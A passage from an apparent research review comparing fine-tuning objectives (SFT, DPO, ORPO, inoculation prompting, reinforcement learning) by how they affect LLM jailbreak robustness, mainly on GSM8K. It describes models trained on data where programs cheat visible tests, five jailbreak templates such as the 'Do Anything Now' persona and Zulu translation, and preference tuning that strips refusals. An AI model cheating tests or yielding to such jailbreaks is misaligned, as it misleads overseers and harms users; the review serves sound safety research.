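The first three methods share one objective, since conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting are SFT on altered data.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues designed inoculation prompting (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) for flawed training data, such as programs that pass a visible test by cheating. They added an instruction to cheat to each training prompt and left it out when they used the model. The trained model then cheated less than one trained without the instruction, presumably because it had learned to cheat only on request. GSM8K's correct solutions to mathematics problems contain no bad behaviour to request, so it isn't obvious why the method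 should help there. Wichers and colleagues did find no significant loss of task performance on clean data. In their own tests with flawed data, compliance with harmful requests fell slightly in two models and rose in a third.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) comes from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*. They had noticed that SFT on the chosen responses in Anthropic's preference data also made the rejected responses more likely. Their loss therefore adds a penalty to SFT:

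$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the response's tokens, so length does not count against a response. The penalty shrinks as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. If $p_\theta$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. If $p_\theta$ for the rejected response then falls to 0.1, the ratio becomes 9 and the penalty 0.11. Vennemeyer and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.05, which makes ORPO mostly SFT. At that weight, the fall from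 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the total loss by only 0.02, while the SFT part stays at 0.69 per token.

### Results on GSM8K

The attacks were five fixed jailbreak templates. Each told the model to open with an agreeable phrase, adopt the "Do Anything Now" persona, play an unrestricted assistant, translate the request into Zulu before answering, or write the answer as a Wikipedia article. A model trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark judged the responses.

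At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the six methods had similar ASRs, perhaps mainly because the models had changed so little. With two examples per update, 25,000 tokens of GSM8K allow only about 25 updates. Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 examples with LoRA did little damage to the original model.

The methods diverged at larger training budgets. SFT and DPO made the models more vulnerable as their accuracy rose, and ORPO had the lowest ASR. Gemma showed the same pattern. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO version of Llama had an ASR of 8.7% and answered 60.0% of the mathematics problems correctly. The version trained with inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5%. Inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts but keeps the SFT loss, therefore made the model almost as robust as ORPO did, with accuracy 13.5 percentage points higher.

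Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective becomes "a primary driver of adversarial robustness" as training grows. Their table of ASRs averaged over all budgets gives weaker support:

| Method, GSM8K | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8% |
| SFT | 8.5% |
| DPO | 9.1% |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | 11.5% |

ORPO still has the lowest average ASR, but it is only 1.7 points below SFT. An average can hide a late divergence because it weights small and large budgets equally. For instance, if the two methods diverged only at the last two of six budgets, an average gap of 1.7 points would mean a gap of about 5 points at each of those two. That would be a real but modest effect, and identically trained models can differ by several points by chance. ORPO also slowed the damage but did not prevent it, since its ASR at 800,000 tokens was above its average.

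Vennemeyer and colleagues name KL regularisation and ORPO as the two methods that best limit vulnerability. This is harder to reconcile with the table, where KL regularisation has the highest average of these four. An advantage at large budgets could explain this only if KL regularisation did much worse at small ones, where the methods were supposedly alike. The weight on its penalty was only 0.001, so it may have behaved much like SFT. If so, the 3-point difference between the two would roughly indicate how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the objective, and ORPO's lead over SFT is smaller than 3 points.

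One result suggests that the KL penalty did have an effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how often the models gave answers typical of manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic personalities. At 400,000 tokens and above, such answers became more common after SFT but hardly changed after ORPO or KL-regularised training. Inoculation prompting did no better than SFT here, so its protection against jailbreaks did not extend to these traits. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which studied a different setting, reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. This is another reason for caution about the method, and a test with five fixed jailbreaks could easily miss such a weakness.

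On the other three datasets, the confidence intervals of the methods' average ASRs overlap. Small differences may exist there, but the evidence for a ranking comes almost entirely from the mathematics dataset.

### Differences other than the objective

Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed across objectives, but DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe rejected responses that SFT did not use. ORPO might have stayed robust because the model was still receiving safety training during the mathematics task. If so, the model gained robustness from the data, and the result is not evidence that the objective preserves the robustness a model already has. Repeating the ORPO run with harmless rejected responses, such as wrong answers to the same problems, would help separate the two explanations.

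The rejected responses alone cannot be enough to lower ASR, because DPO had them too and its average ASR was slightly higher than SFT's. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term anchors the model to the task while the comparison with rejected responses discourages unsafe text, and that DPO lacks such an anchor. This explanation is plausible and resembles Zhao and colleagues' reason for adding an SFT term in DOOR.

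It is unclear, however, whether the DPO run used standard DPO. The formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues print leaves out the reference model, which could be a slip in the text or a real difference in the training. In standard DPO, every pair starts with the same gradient weight of 0.5. Without the reference model, the starting weight depends on the log-probabilities the model already gives the two responses. If the chosen response's log-probability starts 50 higher and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is $\sigma(-5)$, or about 0.007. A safety-trained model may already give many safe responses a much higher probability than unsafe ones, so such pairs would teach it very little.

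ORPO's lower accuracy also makes its ASR hard to compare with the others, because a method that changes the model less will tend to learn less of the new task and disturb fewer refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should compare safety after fine-tuning at a specific level of capability. Here, researchers could train ORPO until it reached 73.5% accuracy, or stop the other methods at 60.0%, and then compare ASRs. If the token budget counted both responses in each pair, the ORPO model was also trained on fewer mathematics problems than the SFT model.

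Their own experiments show how much results can depend on when training stops. They trained four chat models with LoRA for five passes through each dataset. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first pass or two, then less common. Vennemeyer and colleagues' largest training budget is only about a fifth of one pass through GSM8K, so the rise in harmful responses they saw after SFT might have reversed with more training.

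Whether a model appears safer after training also depends on the test. The most accurate GSM8K-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses 6.9% of the time, up from 5.1% before training. But by the end of training on GSM8K, the model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench and less safe on a set of requests from BeaverTails. Training on multiple-choice questions led one Qwen model to answer harmful requests with single letters, and the automated judge scored many of these answers as unsafe.

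### Reinforcement learning on harmless tasks

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, make a similar case for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the model that best meets this objective is exactly as safe as its reference model if a response's chance of being correct is unrelated to its chance of being safe. In their tests, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points on average after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, but rose by 24.8 points after SFT on mathematics.

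These averages don't isolate the effect of the objective either. The SFT results come from two published models trained on different data, and most of the reinforcement learning models were smaller and started from other models. The closest comparison uses models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On 1,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, the starting model gave harmful responses 9.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this rate to 15.7%, while the two SFT models reached 27.5% and 50.3%. On four smaller sets of requests, the effect of reinforcement learning was too small to distinguish from chance.

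As with Tülu 3, the effect of a preference objective depends on the training pairs. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ORPO was the most effective of six methods at removing safety when the pairs favoured unsafe answers, and DPO was the most effective at restoring it when they favoured safe ones. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues) reports that preference tuning on even a few harmless pairs can weaken refusals, because the objective strengthens whatever the pairs reward.
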